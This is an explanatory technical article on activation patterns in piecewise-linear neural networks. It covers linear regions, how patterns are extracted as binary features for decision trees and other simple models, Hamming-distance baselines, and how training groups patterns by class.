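# Neural network activation patterns as interpretable features for simple models

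## Piecewise-linear networks, activation patterns and linear regions

An activation pattern records which neurons in a neural network are on while it processes one input, usually as a list of 1s and 0s. In networks built from ReLU neurons, the simplest common kind, this list determines exactly which linear function the network computes for that input. Each entry is also a yes-or-no fact about the input, so a much simpler model, such as a decision tree, can use the list to predict the network's output. A person can inspect a small tree more easily than a network with thousands or millions of weights. How well the tree describes the network depends on what information the pattern contains.

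A network takes a list of numbers x, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and passes it through a series of layers. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its own weights, sums the results and adds a bias. It then applies an activation function to this total, which is called its pre-activation. The most common activation function in the work described here is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs max(0, z) for a pre-activation z, so positive values pass through unchanged and negative ones become zero. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. The output layer normally only computes weighted sums, and a classifier turns these into an answer by picking the largest or comparing a single sum with a threshold. Training sets the weights and biases so that the answers fit a collection of examples.

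The graph of ReLU consists of two straight pieces. So does that of leaky ReLU, which keeps a small slope for negative values, and maxout, which outputs the largest of several weighted sums, is also made of straight pieces. A network with such activation functions is a piecewise-linear network. (Papers in this area often write "linear" for what mathematicians call affine, a linear function plus a constant.)

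The most suitable definition here comes from *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* (Alexandr and Montúfar, 2025). An input's activation pattern has one entry for each hidden neuron in the network. The entry is 1 if the neuron's output is above zero and 0 otherwise. A pattern can also cover a single layer, and a partial pattern fixes the states of some neurons and leaves the rest free. None of these patterns record the size of a neuron's output.

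Activation patterns have several other names. *Neural networks behave as hash encoders* (2021) uses "neural code", *Unsupervised Representation Learning via Neural Activation Coding* (2021) uses "activation code", and *The Sign Code* (2026) uses "sign code" for a version with values +1 and −1 that also covers smooth activation functions. Other papers use "submask", "binary encoding" or "decision pattern". The word "submask" fits the description in *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks* (2014), where the active neurons form a subnetwork of the full network and different inputs activate different subnetworks.

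### From a pattern to one linear function

Suppose the pattern for some input is known. A neuron that is on passes its pre-activation along unchanged, which is multiplication by 1. A neuron that is off outputs zero, which is multiplication by 0. For that input, then, the ReLU step of a layer does the same thing as a diagonal matrix D with the layer's pattern along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With two hidden layers, weight matrices W₁, W₂, W₃ and bias vectors b₁, b₂, b₃, the network computes

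f(x) = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

and multiplying out gives

f(x) = (W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁)x + (W₃D₂W₂D₁b₁ + W₃D₂b₂ + b₃).

The first bracket is a single matrix and the second a single vector. Both are fixed for a given activation pattern, so the network applies the same matrix multiplication and vector addition to every input that shares the pattern. The network is nonlinear only because D₁ and D₂ depend on x. Wei, Qi and colleagues (2026) prove the general version in *AffineLens* by induction on the number of layers. Their proof also covers leaky ReLU, where the diagonal holds the two slopes instead of 1 and 0. Some researchers use the combined matrix to explain individual answers.

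The inputs that share one full pattern form an activation region. A first-layer neuron is on when w·x + b > 0, which places x on one side of a hyperplane (a line if there are two inputs, a plane if there are three). If the neuron is off, x lies on the other side or on the hyperplane itself. Once the pattern fixes every state in the first layer, the second-layer pre-activations are also linear in x, so each second-layer state again restricts x to one side of a hyperplane. The same holds for every later layer. An activation region is therefore an intersection of half-spaces, one per neuron. It has flat sides and is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. If the inputs lie in a box, as pixel values between 0 and 1 do, the region is also bounded, which makes it a polytope. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) prove in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few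 Activation Patterns* that activation regions are convex for every piecewise-linear activation function.

The argument works through the layers in order, so it can fail for a partial pattern. If the first layer's pattern is not fixed, the inputs that switch on a second-layer neuron need not form a convex set. In *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, Gaines and Bi (2026) call the boundary of such a neuron a "bent hyperplane". It is flat inside each region that the earlier layers create and bends where it crosses the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer. It can also intersect itself or be disconnected.

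Many strings of 0s and 1s never occur as activation patterns. For example, Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2023), in *Locally linear attributes of ReLU neural networks*, give a network with inputs x and y that computes 2·ReLU(x + y + 1) − 4·ReLU(x + y) − 1. It solves the exclusive-or problem, since the output is positive when one input is 1 and the other −1, and negative when both are 1 or both are −1. Two neurons would allow four patterns, but only three occur, because turning the first neuron off and the second on would require x + y to be at most −1 and also above 0. The list of patterns that do occur is fairly robust to small weight changes, at least in networks without biases. For those networks, Finkel, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties*, prove that almost every choice of weights has a neighbourhood in which the list of patterns found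 on full-dimensional regions stays the same.

Activation regions differ from linear regions, although much of the literature treats them as the same. A linear region is a connected set of inputs, as large as possible, on which the network computes one linear function plus a constant. It may contain several activation regions. Hanin and Rolnick point out that this happens when a whole layer outputs zero, because the states of earlier neurons can then change without affecting the output. It also happens when the functions in two neighbouring activation regions coincide, which is rare for weights in general position. Linear regions need not be convex.

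In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) found six definitions of "linear region" in use, no two equivalent. The definitions differ in whether a region must be connected, convex or full-dimensional. One example network has six neurons and eight activation regions, but the function it computes, max(−y, min(0, −x)), has only three linear pieces. Two of the definitions depend on how the network is built, and the other four depend only on the function it computes. Activation patterns also depend on how the network is built, so two networks can compute the same function and have different patterns.

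### Two networks with the same rule

Two tiny networks make the point concrete. Each has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and one hidden layer of two neurons.

Network A has the hidden neurons ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and answers "positive" when their sum exceeds 0.5.

Network B has two hidden neurons, ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 0.5) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − 0.5), and classifies an input as "positive" when their sum exceeds 0.

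Both apply the rule that the answer is positive when |x₁ − x₂| is above 0.5. On every input they agree.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | A: hidden outputs | A: pattern | B: hidden outputs | B: pattern | Answer of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.8, 0 | 10 | 0.3, 0 | 10 | positive |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.2, 0 | 10 | 0, 0 | 00 | negative |
| (0.1, 0.9) | 0, 0.8 | 01 | 0, 0.3 | 01 | positive |

In network B, the pattern determines the class. Patterns 10 and 01 are always "positive", 00 is always "negative", and 11 cannot occur. In network A, pattern 10 occurs for both a positive and a negative input, because it records only that x₁ is larger than x₂. The class depends on how much larger x₁ is, which A encodes in the magnitude of its sum. On pattern 10, the formula above reduces that sum to x₁ − x₂, which the output layer compares with 0.5.

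The difference lies in where each network applies its threshold. In B, the 0.5 is in the biases of the hidden neurons, so crossing the threshold switches a neuron. A's hidden neurons have no biases. Finkel and colleagues note that the regions of a network without biases are cones, so multiplying an input by a positive number never moves it out of its region. For example, multiplying (0.6, 0.4) by 4 gives (2.4, 1.6). The difference between the coordinates grows from 0.2 to 0.8 and the class changes, but A's pattern stays at 10.

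This matters for any downstream learner, meaning a simple model trained on features taken from a network. Such models include nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the answer of the most similar stored example, logistic regression, which adds up weighted features to get the probability of a class, and decision trees. A downstream learner's accuracy is how often its answer is correct, and its fidelity is how often it gives the same answer as the network, right or wrong.

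The simplest downstream learner is a lookup table from patterns to classes. For B, a table can match the network on all three inputs. For A, a table must give one answer for pattern 10, so it can match the network on at most two. Now suppose the correct label for (0.6, 0.4) is "positive", which both networks get wrong. B's table still has 100% fidelity (agreement with its network), but its accuracy (agreement with the correct labels) is two thirds. A table for A that assigns "positive" to both 10 and 01 has 100% accuracy but a fidelity of only two thirds.

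### How many regions a network has

A network with N hidden neurons has 2ᴺ conceivable patterns. Most early theory was about how many of them can occur, because researchers took the number of linear regions as a measure of how complicated a function the network can represent.

With one hidden layer, the number of linear regions follows from a classical result about hyperplanes. In general position, m hyperplanes divide n-dimensional space into C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n) regions, where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from m. When m is at most n, this sum equals 2ᵐ, so every activation pattern occurs. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) describes this extreme case for a single layer. When m is much larger than n, the sum is close to mⁿ/n!. For 96 neurons and two inputs, it gives 1 + 96 + 4,560 = 4,657 regions.

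Depth raises the ceiling enormously. If a layer computes a zigzag and the next layer applies the same zigzag to the result, the second one repeats inside every straight stretch of the first, and the numbers of pieces multiply instead of adding. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) builds on constructions of this sort to show that a network with n₀ inputs and L hidden layers of widths n₁ to n_L (each at least n₀) can reach at least

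⌊n₁/n₀⌋^n₀ × … × ⌊n_{L−1}/n₀⌋^n₀ × [C(n_L, 0) + … + C(n_L, n₀)]

linear regions, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Arrange the same 96 neurons in three layers of 32, again with two inputs, and the formula gives 16² × 16² × 529, or about 34.7 million.

That figure holds for the best possible choice of weights. For random weights and biases, Hanin and Rolnick proved in 2019 that the expected number of activation regions per unit volume of input space is at most (T × N)ⁿ/n!, where N is the number of neurons, n the number of inputs and T a constant that depends on how steep the neurons' functions are and how tightly the biases cluster. Depth affects this bound only through T. With one input, a new region begins wherever some neuron's pre-activation crosses zero. For a single neuron to create many regions, its pre-activation would have to cross zero many times, which requires either very steep functions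 or finely tuned biases. Both are rare when the weights and biases are random. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), their companion paper, similarly shows that at initialization the average number of regions along a line grows only in proportion to the number of neurons.

Hanin and Rolnick estimate that a network with two inputs and three layers of 32 neurons has 96²/2 = 4,608 regions over the whole plane, almost the same as a network with one layer of 96. Networks of this shape started near 4,608 regions. When Hanin and Rolnick trained them to memorize random labels, a task in which having many regions helps, the count never rose by more than a small factor.

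Later counts show that "changes little in training" is too strong as a general statement. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity Saturation*, enumerated every region of a 32-32-32 network inside the square from −1 to 1. They found about 1,151 regions before training. After 50,000 passes over 200 randomly labelled points there were 2,436, and with 500 points there were 4,229. With 10,000 points the count fell to 41, a drop from the initial count by a factor of nearly 30. But that network also failed to form a usable boundary between the classes, so the collapse looks more like a symptom of failed training than a property of networks that work. With three inputs the count fell much less, from about 12,657 to 6,163 after 100 passes over 100,000 points.

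The number of inputs affects the number of regions more than any of this. For a single layer of 64 neurons, Wei and colleagues counted 742 regions in a two-dimensional box and 2,149,855 in a five-dimensional one. An image of a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard test collection, has 784 pixels, and nobody enumerates regions in a space with that many dimensions. Stargalla and colleagues show that exact counting is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, which rules out an efficient general algorithm under standard assumptions. With two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether a network has more than one linear region is NP-hard, when regions are defined by the function the network computes.

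Researchers who work with images therefore count regions on two-dimensional slices. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026) took a slice through three MNIST images and found 12,817 regions for an ordinary classifier with 88.0% accuracy. A network trained with SimCLR, a method that learns from altered copies of images without using labels, had 4,297 regions and 83.5% accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, the ordinary classifier had almost ten times as many regions as the SimCLR network (78,178 against 8,080), with accuracies of 80.1% and 75.7%. The networks with fewer regions were also somewhat less accurate, so the comparison is not quite like for like, but the number of regions plainly has no simple relationship to accuracy.

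Part of the reason may be that many regions have nearly the same linear function as nearby regions. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) cites an earlier analysis that found this in trained networks. Sattelberg and colleagues grouped regions with similar functions and kept much of the original performance.

Two neighbouring regions share a face, and crossing it switches exactly one neuron. Their patterns therefore have a Hamming distance of one, meaning that they differ in one position. Gaines and Bi prove that, for almost all weights, a network with n inputs has regions with at most 2n neighbours on average, whatever its width and depth. For MNIST, which has 784 inputs, that average is at most 1,568, even though the input space contains far more regions than anyone could list.

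A downstream learner doesn't need the list, only the patterns of the inputs in its dataset, and each of those takes one pass through the network to compute. The size of the partition is still a problem. Sattelberg and colleagues observe that, with many inputs and a complex network, regions typically outnumber training examples. A new input will then often have a full pattern that no training example had, so a lookup table like the one used for network B would have no entry for it.

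## Turning a forward pass into a binary feature vector

A downstream learner needs each input as a fixed-length list of features. Producing that list takes one forward pass, the computation that carries an input from the network's first layer to its output.

1. Freeze the network: fix the weights and switch off whatever behaves differently during training.
2. Run an input through it.
3. Record the pre-activation of every neuron in the chosen layers.
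4. Write 1 for each pre-activation above zero and 0 for the rest.
5. Join the bits from the chosen layers into one list, always in the same order.
6. After doing this for the whole training set, delete the positions that never change.
7. Store the remaining bits, and delete the same positions from the pattern of every later input.

Freezing the network keeps an input's pattern from changing because of dropout or batch normalization, two common training techniques. Dropout disables random neurons, so the same input would give a new pattern on each pass. Batch normalization rescales a neuron's values by the average and spread of the current batch, so the pattern would depend on the other inputs in the batch. Patterns can only be compared within one trained network, since neuron 5 in one network has no particular relation to neuron 5 in another.

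*The Sign Code* records pre-activations with hooks, small functions that run whenever a layer produces its output. *On-Off Pattern Encoding and Path-Count Encoding as Deep Neural Network Representations* (Jung, Choi and colleagues, 2024) instead reads the state from the neuron's output after the ReLU. Both methods give the same bits, because max(0, z) is above zero exactly when z is. If batch normalization sits between the weighted sum and the ReLU, the value to threshold is the normalized one, and a hook placed before the normalization will get some bits wrong.

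Step 6 can delete many positions. *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks* shows the states of ten ReLUs for 100 inputs, and one of them is off for all 100. In the feedforward networks of *The Sign Code*, most neurons could become effectively always on or always off once layers had 512 neurons or more. A position that is constant across the training examples can't help a downstream learner tell them apart. It may still change for an unusual input, so anyone who wants to detect such inputs should keep the full pattern.

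Binary activation patterns take up little space. A 4,096-bit pattern takes 512 bytes, and *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks* gives a figure of about 0.5 GB for the patterns of the whole ImageNet training set, which has over a million photographs. Storing the same layer's outputs as 32-bit numbers would take 32 times as much space.

### One layer or all of them

*Understanding Locally Competitive Networks* uses only the last hidden layer, on the grounds that deeper layers respond to more abstract properties of the input. *Neural networks behave as hash encoders* compares the layers of networks with five hidden layers of 40 neurons each, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes. The first layer gave almost every image its own pattern, but simple classifiers did poorly on those patterns. In later layers, more images shared a pattern and the classes became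 easier to separate. Classifiers did about as well with the last layer's 40 bits as with all 200 bits from the five layers.

Jung and colleagues replaced one layer's outputs with on/off values, scaled to the layer's usual level, and measured the network's accuracy without retraining it. In small networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, accuracy dropped when they did this to middle layers but recovered at the last convolutional layer. In VGG16, a much deeper network for ImageNet, accuracy fluctuated from layer to layer but was again high at the end. The last hidden layer is therefore a sensible default for predicting the class.

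The first layer's bits alone are not enough for studying the shape of the partition. *On Space Folds of ReLU Neural Networks* (Lewandowski, Eghbalzadeh and colleagues, 2025) joins the bits of all hidden layers into one pattern and follows it along a straight line through input space. A first-layer neuron can switch at most once on such a line, because the line crosses its hyperplane at most once, so the number of first-layer bits that differ from the starting pattern never falls. A deeper neuron can switch on and back off, so the full pattern can return towards its start, which the paper calls folding. The paper measures folding as 1 minus the ratio of the greatest number of bits that differ from the starting pattern to the total number of switches along the line. On one path through the input space of a hand-built network, the result was 0 with the first layer's bits and ½ with all layers.

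Using every layer also produces long patterns. In *The Sign Code* they have between 10,000 and 100,000 bits, which makes comparing all pairs of inputs slow. The paper shortens them by writing the bits as +1 and −1, multiplying the list by a random matrix of +1s and −1s, and keeping only the signs of the results, leaving 2,048 bits in one setting and 512 in another. This roughly preserves which patterns are close to each other. But each new bit depends on all the old ones, so a decision tree built on the new bits would no longer refer to individual neurons.

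### Layers that need special treatment

A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position in an image, and each filter produces a grid of outputs called a channel. Each position in each channel gives one bit, so a layer in *The Sign Code* with 256 channels on an 8 × 8 grid has 16,384 bits. Keeping all of them records where each filter responded, but moving an object by one pixel can then change many bits. The paper's alternative is to divide each channel into quarters and take a majority vote in each, which leaves 1,024 bits. Majority voting is a poor choice if the class depends on a small detail, because each quarter covers 16 positions and a filter that responds strongly at only three of them gets a 0.

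Maxout needs a different rule because it outputs the largest weighted sum in each group instead of comparing each sum with zero. *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks* assigns a 1 to the largest sum, the winner, and a 0 to the others. If the three sums in a group are −2, −0.5 and −3, the bits are 010, whereas a threshold at zero would give 000 and not show which linear piece is in use. The bits have to be computed from the sums before the maximum is taken, because the output is a single number that doesn't identify the winner. Local winner-take-all layers keep the winner's value in its own position and set the rest of the group to zero, so the winner is normally visible in the output. In both kinds of layer, a group with a new winner changes two bits, one for the old winner and one for the new.

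Residual networks are built from blocks that add the output of a short branch of layers to the block's own input. *The Sign Code* records states both inside the branch and after the addition, because the two can differ and a full pattern includes both. ResNet-18 has eight such blocks and one initial layer, which gives 17 sets of bits. In a widely used implementation, however, each block has a single ReLU object that runs twice per pass, so a hook attached to it collects both sets of states under one name.

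Vision transformers cut an image into patches and represent each patch as a list of numbers, called a token. Each block first mixes information between tokens, which is called attention, and then passes each token through a small feedforward network. *The Sign Code* takes signs at three points: after attention, in the hidden layer of the feedforward network, and at the end of the block. Only the hidden-layer signs come from neurons with an activation function, so only they are activation patterns in the strict sense. The other two sets are signs of coordinates in a running total, and nothing in the network switches when one of these coordinates crosses zero, though the signs may still be useful features. Attention weights are always positive, so their signs never vary and there is nothing to record. Each token has its own bits, so with 65 tokens of 256 numbers, the end of a single block gives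 16,640 bits.

### Smooth activation functions

Many newer networks use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU. SiLU multiplies the pre-activation z by a sigmoid of z, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. GELU multiplies z by the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. Both multipliers are positive, so the output has the same sign as z, as it also does with tanh.

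| Activation function | Output for z = −1 | Output for z = 1 | Does the output's sign give the state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 1 | yes, counting 0 as off |
| SiLU | −0.27 | 0.73 | yes |
| GELU | −0.16 | 0.84 | yes |
| tanh | −0.76 | 0.76 | yes |
| softplus | 0.31 | 1.31 | no |
| sigmoid | 0.27 | 0.73 | no |

Thresholding the pre-activation works for all six, which is a good reason to record it instead of the output. Each bit still indicates which side of a hyperplane the previous layer's output is on. With a smooth activation such as GELU, however, the network no longer has exact linear regions. A GELU neuron that is "off" still outputs a small negative number, and its slope changes continuously, so no fixed matrix D can represent the layer. The function applied to inputs that share a pattern is smooth but generally not linear.

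*The Sign Code* states that networks with the same weights have the same signs whichever sign-preserving activation function they use. This is true of the first hidden layer but not of later ones. Suppose two first-layer neurons have pre-activations −1 and 1, and a second-layer neuron multiplies their outputs by 2 and 1. With ReLU, the second-layer neuron's pre-activation is 2 × 0 + 1 = 1, so the neuron is on. With tanh, its pre-activation is 2 × (−0.76) + 0.76 = −0.76, so the neuron is off.

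For a smooth activation function, whether zero is the right threshold has to be tested by experiment. A ReLU neuron starts to contribute when its input rises above zero. A sigmoid has no such point, and *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks* calls thresholding it somewhat arbitrary and advises trying several values. *The Sign Code* supports zero for SiLU, GELU and tanh with classification experiments, but reports none for softplus. An even function such as z² gives the same output for z and −z, so the sign of z has no effect downstream, and a threshold on the size of z would make more sense.

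### More than one bit per neuron

With a single bit per neuron, outputs of 0.01 and 100 are encoded the same way. In *Explaining Predictions of Deep Neural Classifier via Activation Analysis*, Stano, Benesova and Marták (2020) use several bits per neuron to keep some of the difference. For each class and each neuron, they fit a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell curves, to the neuron's outputs over the training images of that class. They chose two curves because the outputs they examined had at most two peaks. Each curve provides one bit, which is 1 if the output lies within one variance of the curve's center. With M neurons and T curves per neuron, the code has M × T bits.

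Suppose a neuron's curves have centers 0 and 2 and variances 0.1 and 0.5. The first bit is 1 for outputs from −0.1 to 0.1, and the second is 1 for outputs from 1.5 to 2.5. An output of 0.05 gives the bits 10, 1.8 gives 01, and 0.9 gives 00. The ordinary on/off rule would give 1 for all three outputs.

Another rule sets a curve's bit to 0 for every image if the curve's peak is too low compared with the average peak. Narrower bell curves have higher peaks, so this rule discards the broad curves, which describe outputs with no typical value.

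The code depends on the scale of the outputs because it uses the variance as a width instead of the more usual standard deviation. If every output in the example were ten times larger, the intervals would run from −10 to 10 and from −30 to 70, and the third output's code would change from 00 to 11. On/off bits don't depend on scale in this way. The curves also differ between classes, so the same bit means different things for images of different classes. Stano and colleagues use the code to find similar images within the class that the network predicted, which suits it better than training a classifier on all classes at once would.

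### Hamming distance

The normalized Hamming distance between two patterns is the number of positions in which they differ, divided by their length. Take these two patterns of eight neurons:

| Neuron | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Second input | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Different? | no | no | yes | no | yes | no | no | no |

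The two vectors differ at neurons 3 and 5, so the distance is 2/8 = 0.25. A computer gets the "different" row with a single XOR operation on the stored bits and then counts the 1s. If the vectors use +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, the number of differences can be found from their dot product, which equals the length minus twice the number of differences. Here it is 8 − 2 × 2 = 4.

If neurons 2 and 8 are off for the entire dataset and step 6 removes them, the distance rises to 2/6, or about 0.33. All other distances grow by the same factor, so every input keeps the same nearest neighbors. But a fixed cutoff such as "closer than 0.3" would give different results.

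Hamming distance counts all neurons equally, so when patterns cover several layers, the widest layer has the most influence. It also counts two inputs as agreeing on a neuron that is off for both, so patterns with few 1s look similar whatever the inputs are. If each neuron is on for a random 5% of inputs, two unrelated patterns differ on average in only 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of positions. Stano and colleagues allow weights that count a position more heavily the more images of the class have a 1 there.

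### The distance an untrained layer already gives

Two images of the same class may have a low distance because they look alike, and even random neurons respond to visual similarity. A low distance therefore does not by itself show that the network has learned anything about the class.

In a layer without biases, a neuron with weights w is on for an input x when w·x > 0. For two inputs x and y at an angle θ, w·x and w·y depend only on the projection of w onto the plane containing x, y and the origin. If the weights are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, w is equally likely to point in any direction, and so is its projection within that plane.

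The directions that turn the neuron on for x form a half-circle centered on x. Those for y form the same half-circle rotated by the angle θ. The two overlap on an arc of length π − θ, out of a full circle of 2π, so the neuron is on for both inputs with probability (π − θ)/2π. *Convex Optimization of Spiking Neural Networks with Global and Approximation Guarantees* (2026) proves this formula in the same way. By symmetry, the neuron is off for both with the same probability. The neuron's states therefore agree with probability 1 − θ/π, which *Analysis and Extension of Arc-Cosine Kernels for Large Margin Classification* (2011) uses as a measure of similarity between inputs. The states differ with probability θ/π, which is also the expected normalized Hamming distance over the whole layer, regardless of the number of neurons.

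For inputs 60 degrees apart, on average one third of the neurons are on for both, one third are off for both, and one third are on for only one. At 90 degrees, an average of half the neurons are on for only one. Individual layers vary around these averages, but wide layers vary little. With 1,000 neurons and an angle of 60 degrees, the standard deviation of each fraction is about 1.5 percentage points.

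The formula also accounts for the random compression described earlier. The two eight-bit patterns above, written as +1/−1 lists, have a dot product of 4, so they are 60 degrees apart. Their compressed versions would differ on about a third of positions, rather than the quarter on which the originals differ. Patterns that are further apart stay further apart on average, so the compression approximately preserves the order of distances.

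The baseline depends on how the data are prepared. Raw pixel values are never negative, so no two images are more than 90 degrees apart and the expected distance can't exceed one half. Subtracting the average image first allows larger angles. Without biases, the regions are cones, so an input's length has no effect on its activation pattern. *Non-Gaussian Hyperplane Tessellations and Robust One-Bit Compressed Sensing* (2018) shifts the hyperplanes at random so that length matters. Biases also shift the hyperplanes in a network, but the θ/π formula then no longer holds.

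Depth also changes the baseline. In a wide untrained ReLU layer, the arc-cosine formulas imply that inputs at angle θ produce outputs at a smaller angle, whose cosine is (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/π. For inputs at 60 degrees, the output angle is about 52.5 degrees, so their activation patterns would differ on 29% of neurons in a second random layer, compared with 33% in the first. For inputs at 90 degrees, the share falls from 50% to 40%. The gap between similar and dissimilar pairs narrows with each layer, while the random variation stays about the same. This may be why the plots in *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks* show some grouping of MNIST digits in an untrained first layer and none in a deeper untrained one.

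Patterns from random layers can be useful features. *To go deep or wide in learning?* (2014) cites earlier work in which classifiers on top of random layers did well on many tasks, and improved as the layers grew wider. Distinct patterns don't show that a network has learned, either. *Neural networks behave as hash encoders* found that an untrained network gave almost every MNIST image its own pattern.

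Measuring what training has added therefore requires comparing the trained network with an untrained copy that has random weights, using the same layer and data preparation. Suppose two images of one class are 60 degrees apart and their patterns in a trained first layer differ on 10% of neurons. That 10% should be compared with the 33% expected before training. Images of different classes need checking too. If their patterns now differ on just 10% of neurons as well, the likely explanation is that many neurons have stopped changing state for any input, and the patterns have not become any better at separating the classes.

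## How training groups activation patterns by class

Training a classifier tends to make the activation patterns of inputs in the same class more similar than they are in an untrained copy of the network. The loss that training minimizes measures how far the classifier's answers are from the correct labels and has no term for activation patterns. The similarity is a side effect of how gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts each neuron's weights.

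### How a neuron's boundary moves

Consider a ReLU neuron that receives the list of outputs h from the previous layer, so that its pre-activation is w·h + b. Let δ be the rate at which the loss on this input changes as the neuron's output grows. If the neuron is on, a gradient descent step with learning rate η changes w by −ηδh and b by −ηδ. If the neuron is off, the ReLU is flat and the input leaves w and b as they were. Now take a second input, for which the previous layer's outputs are h′. With the earlier layers held fixed, the step changes the neuron's pre-activation for this second input by

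−ηδ(h·h′ + 1).

The larger the dot product h·h′, the more the second input moves along with the first.

Suppose the neuron's outgoing weights are 1 to class A and −1 to class B, and the network gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 on one image of each class. With cross-entropy loss, δ is −0.8 for the A image and 0.8 for the B image. Let both pre-activations be 0.15, the learning rate 0.1, the length of each h 1, and the dot product between the two 0.2. In one step, the A image's contribution raises its own pre-activation by 0.08 × 2 = 0.16, and the B image's contribution lowers it by 0.08 × 1.2 = 0.096, for a net gain of 0.064. The B image's pre-activation falls by the same amount. If δ stays about the same, the B image's pre-activation drops below zero at the third step, and the neuron switches off for that image. The first A image's contribution alone raises the pre-activation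 of another A image, whose dot product with the first is 0.9, by 0.152, so the two A images tend to stay on the same side of the boundary.

The neuron may not stay off for the B image. That image no longer contributes to the step, so the A image's contribution now raises the B image's pre-activation by 0.096, from −0.042 to 0.054, which turns the neuron back on. Such flips become rarer as the probability of the correct answer approaches 1, because δ shrinks towards zero.

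In deeper layers, h is the output of neurons that have already begun to separate the classes. Two images of the same class are therefore more similar in h than in their pixels, and each training step moves them together more closely. This is probably why grouping gets stronger with depth.

A low loss doesn't guarantee grouping, though. Of the two small networks described earlier, network A follows the same rule as network B but with a pattern that mixes the classes. Training may also barely move the region boundaries. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (Patel and Montúfar, 2025) contrasts an active regime, in which training moves the regions a lot, with "lazy" training, in which the network fits its data while the regions stay roughly in place. A lazily trained network would keep most of the patterns that its random starting weights produced.

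### Fewer patterns in deeper layers

Mouton and Davel (2022), in *Exploring Layerwise Decision Making in DNNs*, trained ten networks on 55,000 MNIST images. The networks had one to ten hidden layers of 100 neurons each. They trained each network until it classified every training image correctly, then counted the distinct activation patterns in each layer. The first layer had nearly as many patterns as images. The count fell sharply with depth, and the last few layers of the deeper networks had only one or two patterns per class. Results on Fashion-MNIST were similar.

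A small number of patterns is only useful if each pattern occurs in a single class. In each of the ten MNIST networks of width 100, no pattern occurred in more than one class at any layer. This is a strong result for the last layers, where tens of thousands of images shared a handful of patterns, but it means little for the first layer, where hardly any two images had the same pattern. The Fashion-MNIST networks of the same width had a few patterns shared between classes in the first layer and almost none from the third layer on.

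Narrower networks mixed the classes more. With 20 neurons per layer on MNIST and 40 on Fashion-MNIST, the first layer had far fewer distinct patterns, and images of different classes shared many of them. This mixing declined with depth. Mouton and Davel suggest that a narrow layer forces images to share patterns. But 20 neurons allow 2²⁰ patterns, slightly over a million, and 55,000 images would have about 53,600 distinct patterns if each neuron were on or off independently with equal probability. The images must therefore have shared patterns because the neurons were strongly correlated, or were on for nearly all images or nearly none.

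When images from different classes share a pattern, some of them are often atypical. At the fifth layer of a ten-layer MNIST network of width 20, four atypical fives shared a pattern with 3,221 threes, more than half of all the threes in the dataset. In the corresponding Fashion-MNIST network, one shirt shared a pattern with 2,189 pairs of trousers. Other atypical images were in smaller groups, such as a seven that shared a pattern with 45 ones. Some patterns contained only atypical images, such as one shared by two twos and two threes. Mouton and Davel sorted these cases by eye and note that many shared patterns are harder to categorize because images range continuously from typical to atypical.

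The network classified all of these training images correctly, including the four fives. At the fifth layer the fives and the threes had identical states, so the difference between them must have been in the magnitudes, which the later layers used to separate them. A downstream learner that only had this layer's pattern would have to assign all 3,225 images to the same class. Labelling them all "three" would misclassify only 0.12% of them, but those errors would all fall on unusual images, which may be the ones a user most wants explained. Mouton and Davel build decision trees from these same patterns, so patterns shared by more than one class matter there too.

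### When the patterns settle

*Understanding Locally Competitive Networks* tracks the activation patterns of MNIST images through training. After each epoch (one pass through the training set), the researchers recorded every neuron's state for every example and counted how many examples each neuron had flipped on since the previous epoch. In the first few epochs, the average neuron flipped on up to 20% of the examples. After about three epochs, this fell below 5% and kept falling. The results come from a single run with 500 weight updates per epoch.

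By the end of training, the patterns had separated by digit. On a two-dimensional map that placed similar patterns close together, the last hidden layer's 1,000-bit patterns for the test images formed ten clear clusters. The map also showed the network's mistakes, such as some fours whose patterns lay among those of the nines.

The weights can keep changing after the patterns have mostly settled. *Regime Change Hypothesis* (Pérez-Corral, Fernández-Hernández et al., 2026) proves that for almost all weights and inputs, a small enough change to the weights leaves an input's pattern unchanged. For almost every input, no pre-activation is exactly zero. Each pre-activation changes continuously with the weights, and there are finitely many neurons, so the weights can change by some margin without any pre-activation changing sign. The size of this margin depends on the input, and the proof doesn't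 show that training ever stays within it.

The researchers trained 18 combinations of model and dataset, from small fully connected networks to language models with ReLU layers. After each batch, they measured the average weight change and the fraction of activation pattern bits that had flipped for a fixed set of validation inputs. They smoothed both curves, rescaled each to its own range and calculated its average height. The weight curve had the higher average in 17 of the 18 cases, by a factor of 3.85 on average. They interpret this as the patterns stabilizing earlier than the weights.

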